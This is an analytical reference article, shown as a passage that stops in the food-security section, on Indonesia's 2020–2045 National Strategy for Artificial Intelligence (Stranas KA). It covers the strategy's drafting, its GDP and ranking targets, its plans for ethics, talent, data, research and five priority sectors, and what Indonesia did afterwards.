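# Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2020–2045 (Stranas KA)

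## What is Stranas KA, and what was it meant to achieve?

Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (*Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial*, or Stranas KA) is the government's plan for developing and using AI between 2020 and 2045. It sets out four focus areas that apply across the economy (ethics and policy, talent, infrastructure and data, and research and industrial innovation), five priority sectors for the use of AI, and a timetable of programmes. The full text, BPPT's *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial Indonesia Tahun 2020-2045* (2020), is about 160 pages long. The title page describes the strategy, which is not a law, as a direction of national policy and a reference for ministries, agencies, local governments and others who work on AI in Indonesia.

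BPPT, the state's Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology, worked alongside the Ministry of Research and Technology. The minister in 2020, Bambang Brodjonegoro, also headed the new National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN). The strategy's end date comes from Vision 2045, also called Golden Indonesia, the national goal of being a developed country by the centenary of independence. The strategy's ethics are based on Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state (belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy through deliberation, and social justice).

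### Drafting and launch

BPPT was working on AI before Indonesia had a strategy for it. By October 2019 the agency, under its head, Hammam Riza, had nearly completed an AI innovation centre, according to Tempo's *BPPT Constructs Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center* (2019). A month later, Tempo's *Govt Eyes Artificial Intelligence Strategy Completion in 2020* (2019) reported that Brodjonegoro had admitted AI was not yet in the national roadmap and said he had asked his ministry to draw up a strategy. There was also pressure from President Joko Widodo, who spoke that month of replacing a number of civil service posts with AI, as Iswara (2020) recalled in *Indonesia sets sights on artificial intelligence in new national strategy* when the document came out.

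On 24 February 2020, Brodjonegoro publicly assigned BPPT to coordinate the work (Medcom.id, *Govt to Create National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2020). The agency had already begun. Four days earlier, one of its directors, Michael Andreas Purwoadi, had given July as the completion date (Tempo, *BPPT to Complete National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). In March, Hammam spoke of a six-month drafting period and hoped that a presidential regulation, which would bind ministries, would follow in July (Rizal, *Strategi Pemerintah Kembangkan Teknologi Artificial Intelligence*, 2020).

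Five working groups with 80 members in total drafted the strategy. Four covered one focus area each, and the fifth covered the priority sectors and the "quick wins", short projects meant to show early results. BPPT wanted the members to represent government, universities, industry and communities, which Indonesian planners call the quadruple helix. The chairs were a research-ministry official for ethics, a University of Indonesia academic for talent, Purwoadi for data, an executive of the state bank BRI for research, and a Defence University academic for the fifth group. Technology companies such as Bukalapak, Tokopedia, Telkom, Kata.ai and Nodeflux sent staff. A panel of 19 reviewed their work, including Brodjonegoro, Hammam and officials from the planning agency and the economic, education and communications ministries.

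The "communities" were mostly professional associations, such as the Indonesia Artificial Intelligence Society and a health-technology association. The members' listed affiliations include no trade union, consumer body or human-rights group.

Brodjonegoro launched the strategy on 10 August 2020 in an address for the 25th National Technology Awakening Day (ANTARA, *Ministry launches AI strategy on National Technology Day*, 2020). He said it should help Indonesia move from relying on natural resources to relying on innovation. Within days, people whose views were missing from the working groups responded. Iswara quoted Alia Yofira Karunian of ELSAM, a policy and advocacy institute, who wanted any use of AI to rest on fairness, accountability and transparency, and people to be protected against automated decisions. Wisnu Jatmiko, an AI professor at the University of Indonesia, called the document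 a statement of "good faith" and listed what the country still lacked, starting with reliable internet connections.

Later accounts disagree about the date because the document has three. Brodjonegoro and Hammam signed their prefaces in July 2020, which is probably why Digital Watch's *The Indonesian National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives that month. The government released the document as an e-book at the August launch. New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) uses the launch date in *Indonesia’s National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). BPPT's press issued the first printed edition in December. 10 August is the date to use for the policy.

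Its status in 2020 is less clear. In his July preface, Brodjonegoro promised a public consultation in which the whole of Indonesian society would comment on the text. The December printing still promises this consultation as a future event, and its front matter reports no results. Hammam's date for the presidential regulation had also passed by then, and the printed timetable lists the regulation as a task still to do.

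### From strengths and weaknesses to priorities

Stranas KA bases its argument on a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, using headings from a World Economic Forum framework for national AI strategies. The strengths include a young population, a national language and many local ones that could supply distinctive training data, and the largest digital economy in Southeast Asia. The weaknesses include a shortage of AI experts, lecturers and open datasets, and the lack of any rules on AI ethics or a body to supervise AI. Government offices also guarded their own data despite One Data Indonesia, a data-sharing policy set up by presidential regulation in 2019. Most of the threats come from abroad: imported technology dominates the digital market, multinationals buy up Indonesian start-ups, and talented people leave for better pay.

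The four focus areas follow closely from this table, since each addresses a group of weaknesses: a lack of rules, a lack of talent, a lack of data and computing power, and research that industry does not take up. Stranas KA sets out 43 strategies under the four areas, with 19 for ethics and policy and only seven for research. The 2020–2024 timetable reverses this emphasis, with nine of its 83 programmes for ethics and policy and 38 for research.

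The reasons for the choice of sectors are harder to follow. The final five are health, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. BPPT introduces them straight after the focus areas with the words "in addition", without comparing or scoring candidates. Only food security and government are explicitly linked to Vision 2045. The list changed during drafting. Early in 2020 Hammam named health, disasters, electronic government, food and the defence industry, according to ANTARA (2020); in March, according to Rizal, the examples were health, transport, energy and government. Disasters and defence are not among the final five, but the plan still lists tsunami prediction as a quick win and includes research programmes for defence. The final list looks more like the result of negotiation between ministries, which is common enough in national plans,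 than of analysis, though the text presents it that way.

Some secondary summaries list the wrong sectors. The entry *National AI Strategy* (2025) in the OECD's database of AI policies gives the strategy's "sectors of focus" as AI, the internet of things, advanced robotics, augmented reality and 3D printing. These are technologies, not the strategy's sectors. Tempo reported the same list in November 2019 as the research ministry's own areas of interest, and added that only AI belonged to the national strategy. Iswara also attributed the list to the ministry in the week the strategy was launched. It seems to have been misattributed to the strategy sometime after that. The OECD entry also includes the correct five sectors, but labels them national priorities.

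The same entry counts 186 programmes. BPPT's headings give a total of 189, with 83 for the focus areas up to 2024, 48 for 2025–2045 and 58 for the priority sectors. That total is also uncertain, because the food-security table has 15 rows under a heading that gives 14, one finance programme appears twice, and many of the later programmes continue earlier ones. The strategy's name has also been confused. An English-language report on a 2020 AI summit by ANTARA (2020) mistakenly has the minister expressing hopes for the "National Railway Plan", KA also being the usual abbreviation for *kereta api* (train).

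### Sovereign, advanced, just and prosperous

Vision 2045 describes Indonesia at its centenary as sovereign, advanced, just and prosperous, and Stranas KA gives each adjective a meaning for AI. In a *sovereign* Indonesia, Indonesian data serve Indonesian interests and no foreign party controls them. The country will be *advanced* through AI innovations from its own centres of excellence. In a *just* Indonesia, people develop and use AI ethically and responsibly, and in a *prosperous* one, AI helps industry and the public sector to grow fast.

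In practice, this sovereignty means both limiting foreign control and securing the state's own access to data. One of the 43 strategies is a data policy that would make it hard for multinationals to use the nation's data. Stranas KA also proposes a study of a domestic network that could run without ICANN, the American-based body that coordinates internet addresses. One of its goals for infrastructure and data is that the state should be able to obtain all the data it needs for its strategic interests, including data that private digital companies hold. Stranas KA notes the conflict with business secrecy and leaves future sector regulators to strike a balance. It also accepts that Indonesian developers might rent computing power from multinational cloud providers. A country can keep legal control of its data under such an arrangement, but it would still depend on foreign firms for the machines,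 and the text does not settle how much of that dependence is compatible with sovereignty.

### The targets and how to measure them

Stranas KA cites a comparison of six national AI strategies by the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation: those of the United States, China, Britain, France, Finland and South Korea. The comparison found unclear definitions of AI, goals too vague to measure, too little attention to domestic computing capacity and neglect of the wider ecosystem. Stranas KA promises a clear definition and measurable targets, but its two opening chapters explain what "competitive" and "character" mean without defining artificial intelligence.

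The numbers appear at the end of the second chapter, as indicators for research and industrial innovation. That chapter gives no indicator for the ethics and talent focus areas, and its indicator for infrastructure and data is the "number and quality" of every actor and object in that area's list of goals.

| Target | Year | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI effect on GDP of 10.5% | 2030 | Base year, method, source |
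| AI effect on GDP of 22.5% | 2045 | Base year, method, source |
| World top ten in mastery of AI | 2030 | Name of the ranking, starting position |
| World top five in the agro-maritime sector | Unclear | Name of the ranking, starting position, firm date |

The first target is for AI to have an impact on the increase in GDP "of 10.5 percent" by 2030, and the Indonesian wording could mean at least two things. The target may be for AI to make the economy 10.5% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Or it may be for AI to account for 10.5% of that year's growth, which in an economy growing at 5% a year is about half a percentage point, roughly a twentieth of the first effect. The first reading seems more likely, given how consultants usually phrase such forecasts, but BPPT cites no forecast, and none of the 16 items in the bibliography is a study of AI and Indonesian GDP. The strategy also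 has no plan to establish a baseline. Regular measurement of AI's effect on GDP appears only in the timetable for 2025–2045, so half the time to the 2030 target could pass before measurement began.

The ranking targets have a different problem: they depend on "mastery" of AI, but the strategy names no index to measure it. The word was popular at the time. Hammam told Rizal that countries which mastered AI could become superpowers, and Joko Widodo told BPPT much the same, according to *President Jokowi Tells BPPT to Strengthen Tech Innovation Ecosystems*, an account of the speech by the cabinet secretariat (Setkab). The sentence that sets the targets also leaves unclear whether the 2030 date applies to the agro-maritime target. In the last chapter, the principles for the coordinating organisation give a different goal, a place in the world's top five for AI as a whole, with no date.

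Stranas KA's targets have figures and mostly have years, but by the standard the strategy borrows, they lack nearly everything else needed to measure progress. The OECD entry records that an evaluation of the strategy exists but that its results are not public, so someone may have tried to measure progress anyway.

### Where Indonesia stands

Checking the top-ten goal requires choosing a ranking. The closest one published regularly is the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers 195 countries and is produced by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Indonesia ranked 42nd in the 2025 edition, behind Singapore (7th), Thailand (32nd) and Malaysia (37th) but ahead of the Philippines (49th), according to *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025). Indonesia would have to overtake 32 countries to be tenth on this list by 2030. Oxford Insights changed its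 method for 2025, so scores are a poor guide to progress. The regional order gives some indication, and Indonesia ranked eighth in East Asia in both the 2024 edition, according to Databoks' *Singapore the Most AI Ready East Asian Nation*, and the 2025 edition, according to Cruz's list.

This index measures government readiness, which is quite different from mastery of a technology. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is closer, since its 42 indicators include research and economic strength. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) reports that India ranks behind the United States and China on that tool. China is only sixth on the Oxford list, so the choice of index can move a country several places, and a government that leaves the choice open until 2030 can pick the one that ranks it higher. The agro-maritime target is even harder to assess,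 because neither index ranks countries by their use of AI in farming and fishing.

Two other 2025 figures that sometimes come up in this discussion measure something else. The OECD gave Indonesia 0.61 on its Digital Government Index, which covers online administration in general, against a member average of 0.70. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) places Indonesia near the top of the world in public optimism about AI, at 80%, just behind China's 83%.

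## What did it plan for ethics, talent, data and research, and what followed?

Rankings are a poor guide to whether Indonesia carried out its plans. Stranas KA sets out those plans in four focus areas, each with its own chapter. The national development plan for 2025–2045 has since used similar headings. In *Masa Depan AI Indonesia*, Damanik (2025), a policy researcher at BRIN, lists that plan's priorities for digital transformation as regulation and institutions, people, infrastructure, integrated data, investment, and research. Of these, only investment has no focus area of its own in Stranas KA, and none of the four chapters gives the cost of anything it proposes.

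### Ethics and policy

BPPT admitted that AI rules were lacking and that the existing rules on information security were not working well. It proposed a set of values, several laws and some new bodies to oversee them.

The strategy's values begin with the conditions for trustworthy AI, the first of which is human oversight. With a human *in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, as when a loan officer approves each credit score. With a human *on the loop*, people can intervene during the design and then monitor the system as it runs. With a human *in command*, people oversee everything the system does, including its effects on society, and decide when to use it at all. These definitions and the other conditions, which cover technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental wellbeing, follow almost word for word the guidelines that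 a European Commission expert group published in 2019. The European text adds that having a human in the loop is often neither possible nor desirable. The Indonesian version omits this and gives no guidance on which form of oversight suits which use.

The chapter presents Pancasila as a view of society, a family-like order that puts the many first while respecting the dignity of each person. This is a real difference from the European guidelines, which start from individual rights, but BPPT does not develop it. The chapter does not say what to do when the interests of the many conflict with a person's dignity, for example when a welfare office could catch more fraud by profiling every claimant. It also draws no specific rule from any of Pancasila's five principles. It adds ten more principles from Law 11/2019 on science and technology, including faith in God, scientific truth and respect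 for traditional knowledge.

Stranas KA is firmer on legal responsibility, stating that AI cannot be a legal subject, with its own rights and duties, because it is a product of human technology. This reasoning is weak, since companies are also human creations and the same passage counts organisations as legal subjects. The conclusion is still standard in most legal systems, and it stops anyone from blaming the machine. The chapter lists civil and criminal liability for unintended effects as something to regulate, but does not specify how to divide it between developer, seller and user.

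Critics wanted the strategy to offer more than values. Iswara (2020), in *Care needed in new national AI strategy*, reported that Alia Yofira Karunian of ELSAM had pointed to COMPAS, American software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had found it racially biased. Rudi Rusdiah, who chaired an industry association for big data and AI, also asked for rules against harmful algorithmic errors. SAFEnet's *Priorities and Challenges of Indonesia’s Artificial Intelligence National Strategy (Stranas KA)* is much milder, although SAFEnet is a digital rights group. The essay, by Unggul Sagena of the University of Indonesia, accepts the strategy's aims and treats the difficulties as practical: internet access, skills, public understanding, and the need for a coordinator whom people trust. It is hardly a rights critique, since it does not discuss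 surveillance or automated decisions.

Parliament met part of Alia's demand in September 2022, when it passed what became Law 27/2022 on personal data protection. Article 10 lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or other significant effects on them. Passing this law was the strategy's quick win for ethics, but little of the credit belongs to the strategy, since the communications ministry and parliament were already debating the bill when BPPT wrote about it.

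BPPT had expected the ministry and the National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN) to supervise data protection together. The law instead requires the president to set up a body that answers to the president. Organisations had two years to comply, but the body still did not exist when that period ended in October 2024. People therefore had a right to object but no dedicated regulator to enforce it. Parliament had dropped an earlier version of the cyber security bill in 2019. The strategy gave BSSN the job of getting a law passed, but the bill had still not become law in 2025.

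The plans for new ethics bodies were muddled from the start. Article 39 of Law 11/2019 provides for a multidisciplinary ethics commission that can approve research on ethical grounds, monitor codes of conduct and punish breaches. BPPT wanted this commission to steer national AI policy as well. That is a broad role for an ad hoc body, and its powers are better suited to overseeing research than to overseeing the use of AI, such as by a bank that buys a credit-scoring system. Elsewhere the strategy promises a national data and AI ethics council to oversee responsible use, but the 2020–2024 timetable for the focus areas lists an "AI Council" instead, which would advise the government and settle disputes between data holders and those who want their data.

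Under the strategy, the research ministry was to set up the commission, and BPPT was to audit AI systems in the meantime. In 2021 the ministry merged into the education ministry and BPPT into BRIN, so neither institution assigned these tasks still existed as a separate body.

In December 2023, the communications ministry issued general guidance on AI ethics in Circular 9/2023. The ministry asked companies and operators of electronic systems to respect nine values, including inclusiveness, transparency, accountability and personal data protection. The circular is advisory and creates no penalties of its own. An ethics regulation was still in preparation in 2026.

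The presidential regulation on the strategy was also slow to come. The published text makes it a medium-term task because drafting could take more than a year. SAFEnet later called the regulation "very-soon-to-be". In 2023 MFAT thought it might be issued by the end of that year, with implementing rules in force by the end of 2025, but it was not issued in 2023.

### Talent

BPPT attributes the shortage of AI specialists partly to graduates often lacking the skills that companies want. The chapter has no figures for how many specialists or vacancies there are, so the quick win was to count them. Graduates and employees would enter their details in a government register, which would not match them to jobs. Professional bodies and training institutions would also test people against criteria set by AI companies, and the companies would hire those who passed. The tests would show how many applicants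 were good enough, which the register could not.

Ministries would use these results to draw up a map of AI occupations, then national competency standards, then certificates. A permanent database would track workers who develop products, researchers who invent new ones, and entrepreneurs who start companies. BPPT wanted certification to cover skill and also build national character, and gave the character part to BPIP, the state agency that promotes Pancasila.

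One diagram sketches a national enterprise "on a multinational scale". Its directors would be Indonesians with experience in multinational companies, and a nationwide competition would select its 100 staff. The enterprise would research products and markets, hand that research to universities as they grew stronger, and help new companies start. The chapter names government and industry as stakeholders but does not explain who would own the enterprise.

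Even for simpler tasks, it was unclear who was responsible. The chapter assigns the study of industry's needs to the Ministry of Industry, but the timetable lists the education and research ministries instead. None of the 19 talent programmes for 2020–2024 has a target for the number of graduates or certificates, so the government could complete them all without knowing whether the talent shortage had shrunk.

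In 2020 the manpower ministry approved national competency standards for data science, which it classed as a branch of AI. Certification bodies could then test data scientists against a common list of skills, although many jobs in AI fall outside data science.

The plans for schools took longer to take effect. BPPT wanted primary and secondary pupils to learn computational thinking, the habit of breaking a problem into steps that a computer could carry out. The Ministry of Primary and Secondary Education introduced coding and AI as an elective subject in the 2025–26 school year, starting in the fifth year of primary school. This goes further than the pledge by making AI a subject in its own right, but schools can choose not to offer it. Those without computers or trained teachers are the most likely to leave it out, though their pupils probably need it most.

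Figures on the shortage are still poor. A SAFEnet essay repeats a government estimate that Indonesia would need nearly 130 million digital workers by 2020, which is close to the country's entire labour force. It also describes a state programme to train 1,000 young people. A more common official estimate is that Indonesia needs nine million digital workers between 2015 and 2030, or about 600,000 a year. That figure is plausible, but it covers everyone from network technicians to online marketers, so it cannot show whether the gap in AI skills is closing.

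### Infrastructure and data

Government offices began to digitise in 2003, each in its own way. By 2020 they held conflicting records of the same things, including poor families and farm output. They had also built separate data centres, though BPPT is inconsistent about how many. One passage gives more than 2,700, while another gives more than 700 across 630 agencies, with an average of four per agency. Only 2,700 fits that average (2,700 divided by 630 is 4.3), so the 700 is probably a misprint with its first digit missing.

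The strategy mostly adds detail to One Data Indonesia, which was supposed to end the confusion. The planning agency would appoint data stewards for the five priority sectors first and for other sectors later. Agencies would keep their own databases but connect them to a shared cloud store. Private "data brokers" would run businesses connecting those who hold data with those who need it. Companies and public bodies that register an electronic system would have to describe how other software could exchange data with it, or face sanctions.

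Indonesia did not address the conflicting records on poverty until February 2025, when President Prabowo Subianto ordered agencies to use a single national database of social and economic data, which the statistics agency compiled from several older registers. Bringing government systems together also has risks. In June 2024 attackers encrypted a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, disrupting more than 200 public bodies and the immigration desks at airports. Most of the data there had no backup.

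AI developers had a different problem, a lack of Indonesian training examples. BPPT estimates that a system needs about a thousand labelled examples for each category it has to recognise. For speech, that means about a thousand recordings of every word, in different accents. People have to do most of the labelling by hand. This rule of thumb suited the classifiers of the 2010s, but large language models learn mainly from unlabelled text, so for them the scarce resource is writing in Indonesian and the country's several hundred other languages.

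They also need far more computing power than Indonesian institutions had. BPPT surveyed the machines at several universities and state research bodies. The table below shows the machines' ordinary processor cores and tensor cores, the parts of a graphics chip that speed up AI training.

| Institution | Processor cores | Tensor cores |
|---|---|---|
| BPPT, two centres | 880 | 7,680 |
| LIPI, the state science institute | 2,648 | 0 |
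| University of Indonesia | 240 | 7,296 |
| Bandung Institute of Technology | 2,712 | Not given |
| Gadjah Mada University | 220 | 7,680 |
| Sepuluh Nopember Institute of Technology | 596 | Not given |
| Malang | 100 | Not given |

The listed tensor cores add up to 22,656, equivalent to about 35 of Nvidia's V100, a standard data-centre chip of the time with 640 cores. Each V100 can perform at most about 125 trillion operations a second. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took the equivalent of 3,640 days at a thousand trillion operations a second (3,640 petaflop/s-days). Working together at a third of their top speed, the 35 chips would have needed nearly seven years. The table has blanks, so the true capacity was somewhat higher, but still small compared with what GPT-3 required. The strategy also reproduces an OpenAI chart on which the computing used for the largest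 AI systems doubles every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year.

BPPT mainly proposed sharing existing computing capacity. Data centre owners would form a council and agree on rules for lending one another capacity. The research ministry would study whether people could contribute idle graphics chips in their home computers, as in RenderToken, a scheme that pays owners in cryptocurrency. Pooling helps students and small companies, but chips scattered over the internet are badly suited to training one large model because they must constantly exchange results during training. The tourism and creative economy ministry was the unexpected leader of the related quick win, a shared platform with training data and computing services.

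For larger computing jobs, BPPT proposed an Indonesian National AI Supercomputer Center, open to researchers, companies and government offices. The timetable lists a feasibility study, a design and then four phases of purchases that continue into the 2025–2045 period, but it does not include the machine's size. Some of the computing capacity added since then is private. In 2024 the telecoms company Indosat, working with Nvidia, began renting out AI chips through its subsidiary Lintasarta.

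Foreign cloud companies offered a quicker solution, but BPPT called them a double-edged knife. They bring mature AI services that Indonesian firms can use at once, but Indonesian data flow to them. In Iswara's report, Wisnu Jatmiko advised that the country should have its own cloud to keep confidential information from leaking. BPPT preferred regulation and a code of practice for users, but the 2012 regulation the chapter cites was no longer in force. It had obliged operators of public services to keep their data centres in Indonesia, and the government replaced it in October 2019 with one that lets most private operators store data abroad. Google opened data centres around Jakarta shortly before the strategy's launch, and Amazon followed in 2021 and Microsoft in 2025. Local data centres make services faster and can keep data in the country.

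The strategy treats internet access as a precondition for all of this. It relied on the Palapa Ring, a fibre-optic network with about 35,000 kilometres of undersea cable, and on satellites for places that cable could not reach. The president opened the Palapa Ring in October 2019, although the strategy gives 2020 as its completion date. The government also expected to have its own satellite by the end of 2020, but SATRIA-1, which serves schools, clinics and local government offices in remote areas, did not go into orbit until June 2023.

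### Research and industry

The research chapter has the longest list of obstacles. They include scarce data, foreign competition, weak links between universities and strategic industries, little use of the tax breaks for research, and the lack of a support programme for AI start-ups. BPPT also complains of a weak collective will to produce technology, which is an unusually frank remark for a government plan and a problem that is hard to address with a programme.

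The strategy's main remedies are money and protection for domestic products. It promises larger incentives for research in the priority sectors, rewards for joint projects between companies and universities, and help in bringing inventions to market. Government buyers would favour Indonesian products, and developers could try out new products under relaxed rules in a "sandbox". Preferential buying gives young companies their first customers, but it can also leave public offices with inferior systems, and the chapter sets no quality test for domestic products.

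Little of the research chapter's plan is research in the usual sense. Of its 38 programmes for 2020–2024, 27 are lists of products and services for nine parts of the economy, from chatbots to the prediction of equipment failures. These 27 read as a plan for adopting AI. The timetable names BPPT as the implementer of all 38 programmes, so BPPT's absorption into BRIN a year after the launch affected this focus area more than any other.

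In October 2020, within months of the strategy, the finance ministry issued a regulation that lets companies deduct up to 300% of their spending on qualifying research and development from their taxable income. The deduction was part of a broader tax reform that began in 2019, before the strategy. The full rate depends on conditions such as registering a patent and selling the result, which suit a factory with a new device better than a software company whose models are out of date within a year.

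The clearest progress has been in language technology. BPPT had asked for public datasets that only Indonesia could supply, such as a corpus of Indonesian text. Later in 2020, researchers from universities and companies released IndoBERT, a language model trained on about four billion words of Indonesian. One of them, Ayu Purwarianti of the Bandung Institute of Technology, had served in the strategy's working group on talent. The collaborative project NusaCrowd later brought together 137 datasets in Indonesian and regional languages, some of them not previously public.

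In November 2024 Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched Sahabat-AI, a family of open language models for Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. Its developers further trained models by Meta and Google on local text, with help from Singapore's national AI programme. This approach was sensible given the cost of training from scratch. It produced the kind of local product the strategy aimed for, but it also shows how much such a product can still depend on foreign technology.

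## What did it want AI to do in health, government, education, food and cities?

BPPT wanted the work on talent, data and research to serve five sectors first. The chapter on these sectors lists seven criteria for choosing them, including fit with Vision 2045, the readiness of data and technology, economic and social impact, and relevance to the pandemic. The choices fit these criteria only loosely. The chapter states that the priority sectors have very good conditions for AI, such as available datasets. Yet the strategy also says that hospitals need to digitise their records before AI can be useful there, and that schools manage most of their data by hand. Finance, which BPPT elsewhere calls an early adopter with decades of digital records, is not on the list. BPPT probably gave more weight to need than to readiness, which is defensible for a government but made quick results less likely.

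The 2020–2024 timetable has 16 programmes for health, 10 for bureaucratic reform, 8 for education, 15 for food security and 10 for mobility and smart cities. None of these programmes has a target for users, accuracy or savings.

### The quick wins

BPPT also chose 11 quick wins to build confidence. Each was supposed to take no more than a year, cost little, carry low risk and already be under way at a government body or company. Projects that had already begun by 2020 might have gone ahead without the strategy, so it is hard to credit the strategy with their results.

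Three of the 11 were the data protection law, the talent register and the shared computing platform. The platform is a network that links computing clusters at companies and universities and includes stores of data and code, although BPPT also calls it a training centre. The table below lists the other eight.

| Quick win | What Indonesia already had in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Tsunami prediction | A national warning system that used earthquake data |
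| Farm management, starting with rice | Weather, soil and price data at several agencies |
| Covid-19 chatbot | A government chatbot on WhatsApp |
| Government chatbot platform and staff attendance system | Both in development at BPPT |
| Online learning that groups pupils by ability | A trial in a few primary schools, for mathematics only |
| Rice harvest forecasts from satellite images | Monthly field surveys of rice |
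| Mask detection on public cameras | City camera networks |
| Detection of forest and peat fires | Satellite monitoring of hotspots |

The working group for the quick wins included people from Kata.ai, which makes chatbots, and Nodeflux, which makes video analysis software. Two of the quick wins involve chatbots, and the mask detector analyses video. These companies knew what was feasible within a year, but they also stood to sell the resulting products. None of the seven criteria deals with conflicts of interest.

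The clearest product of the strategy is KORIKA, which coordinates AI research and industry but does not directly serve patients or farmers. Other work cites the strategy without depending on it. For example, New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) uses the strategy as background when suggesting that New Zealand universities and companies join BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency, in research on AI for smart agriculture. Ministries and cities started most of the large systems now in use under their own programmes, independently of the strategy.

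### Health

The pandemic made health a higher priority, and BPPT also points to uneven care. Most regions had fewer hospital beds than the one per 1,000 people that BPPT gives as the World Health Organization (WHO) standard. There were 86 doctors per 100,000 people, against a recommended 100, and 70% of health workers were on Java and Sumatra. Nearly 80% of Indonesians live on those two islands, so the 70% figure is weaker evidence of uneven care than it looks. Distance is the bigger problem, as BPPT recognises when it warns against judging staff numbers by population alone. A small island may have enough nurses for its population and still be a long boat trip from a specialist.

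BPPT wanted AI to support "4P" health care. *Predictive* care estimates a person's risk of disease from their genes and looks for signs of disease before symptoms appear. *Preventive* care acts on that estimate, mainly through healthier habits. *Personal* care fits treatment to the individual, for example by choosing a drug that suits their genes. *Participatory* care depends on patients understanding the information and acting on it. AI would find patterns in genetic data and sensor readings, then explain the results in terms each patient could understand.

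In the health timetable, government clinics and hospitals would first adopt electronic records and connect their systems to exchange data. Facilities on Java, Bali and Sumatra would follow, then those in the rest of the country. Meanwhile, researchers would map the genomes of healthy and sick Indonesians and study how symptoms, behaviour and sensor readings relate to disease. AI to help health workers and the public would come only after this work. BPPT also wanted an independent authority for health data, similar to the financial regulator.

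Indonesia has done much of the basic work in health. In 2022 the health ministry launched SATUSEHAT, a national platform for exchanging health data, and ordered health facilities to adopt electronic records by the end of 2023. The same year it started a programme that aimed to sequence 10,000 people's genomes within two years. The data and genome projects closely match the strategy's timetable, but they are part of the ministry's own reforms, and the ministry runs the platform.

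AI is already useful in tuberculosis screening. Indonesia has about a million new cases a year, more than any country except India. Health teams take portable X-ray machines into communities, and software flags the images that suggest the disease so doctors can test those people first. This helps where radiologists are scarce, the problem BPPT described, but the method spread through international tuberculosis programmes and WHO guidance.

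For Covid-19, the strategy's first chapter proposes AI for early diagnosis, monitoring patients, tracing contacts, projecting cases and deaths, developing drugs and vaccines, and reducing the load on health workers. The quick win was a chatbot to answer questions, screen people for symptoms and refer doubtful cases to a professional. BPPT chose chat because 83% of Indonesian internet users had WhatsApp. The government had opened a Covid-19 chatbot on WhatsApp in March 2020, five months before the strategy's launch. For contact tracing, the government relied on PeduliLindungi, an app that used Bluetooth and later QR codes and needed little AI.

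### Bureaucratic reform

BPPT presents AI as a continuation of the reforms that followed the 1998 fall of President Suharto's government, which protesters brought down partly out of anger at corruption and favouritism. The legal basis is Presidential Regulation 95/2018 on electronic government, which requires public bodies to share applications and infrastructure, and to connect their systems for budgeting, procurement, personnel, archives and complaints. AI would then answer the public's questions and help officials make decisions.

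BPPT also cites Joko Widodo's November 2019 order to replace two ranks of civil servants with AI. Ministries did remove many of these management posts, but mostly by reclassifying the people in them as specialists, and AI played little part.

Four of the ten scheduled programmes are for chatbots and "robotic process automation", which is software that repeats a clerk's steps, such as copying figures between spreadsheets. Such software can follow fixed rules without AI. Two more programmes would analyse public opinion on social media and combine government data for policy decisions.

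The two most promising uses were finding odd items in budgets and helping with audits. In 2019 a Jakarta councillor showed the need for such checks by finding about Rp 82 billion for glue in the city's draft education budget. To find such items automatically, software needs past budgets and reference prices in a consistent form. In GovInsider's *How Indonesia's new national strategy aims to accelerate the growth*, Hammam, by then KORIKA's president, attributed AI's rapid progress partly to the abundance of data on the internet. Internet data is little help here, because much of the necessary data is in the files of ministries and local governments.

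The remaining two programmes concern government staff. The attendance system would recognise an official's face through a phone, check the location by GPS and confirm that the face was a live person's and not a photograph. BPPT recommended it for working from home during the pandemic. It can show that someone was present, but not that they worked. A separate AI system would rate staff performance, but the timetable has no procedure for contesting a rating.

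Government chatbots are now common, and some are older than the strategy. The national health insurer introduced one called CHIKA in 2020. INA Digital, a programme launched in May 2024 to put public services behind one digital identity, was a larger change. In September 2025 the government began a trial in Banyuwangi, East Java, in which people apply for social assistance online and prove who they are with facial recognition. Biometric identification was on BPPT's list, but these projects come from the electronic government programme and a 2023 presidential regulation.

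### Education and research

BPPT says it chose education because it is a basic need and the government already spends heavily on it. The chapter lists eight uses of AI in teaching. Some change the material, through virtual laboratories, educational games and virtual reality lessons. Others adjust to the pupil. An adaptive test, for instance, gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, so it can find a pupil's level with fewer questions.

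The quick win would use such tests to group pupils by ability, and teachers could use the groups to plan lessons and assign pupils to classes. The software would consider both correct answers and speed, and BPPT's longer description adds how often a pupil repeats a question or asks for help. Grouping pupils this way is riskier than BPPT acknowledges, because a slow connection or an unfamiliar device can delay answers and make a pupil seem less able.

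The strategy also proposed "precision learning", in which software would classify pupils as auditory, visual or kinaesthetic learners (said to learn best by hearing, seeing or doing) and choose material to match. Psychologists have found little evidence that matching lessons to these types improves learning.

BPPT recommends research on distinctively Indonesian subjects, such as the country's languages, scripts and dances, and on new methods in deep learning and AI chips. The sector's timetable includes none of this research, as all eight of its programmes are for teaching.

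Adaptive testing did reach schools nationwide. Since 2021 a computer-based national assessment has tested samples of pupils in reading and mathematics, adjusting the difficulty during the test. The education minister announced it in December 2019, before BPPT had finished drafting the strategy, and its purpose is to evaluate schools rather than sort children. In November 2025 Prabowo launched a programme to supply about 288,000 schools with interactive screens. These could display the lessons BPPT had in mind, but would need suitable software to adapt to each pupil.

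### Food security

Stranas KA bases its case for food security on poverty. BPPT proposes to identify vulnerable areas by how food consumption compares with supply, the share of people below the poverty line, and the share of households that spend more than 65% of their income on food. In 2019 the average provincial poverty rate was 9.22%, and the highest rates were mostly in the east.

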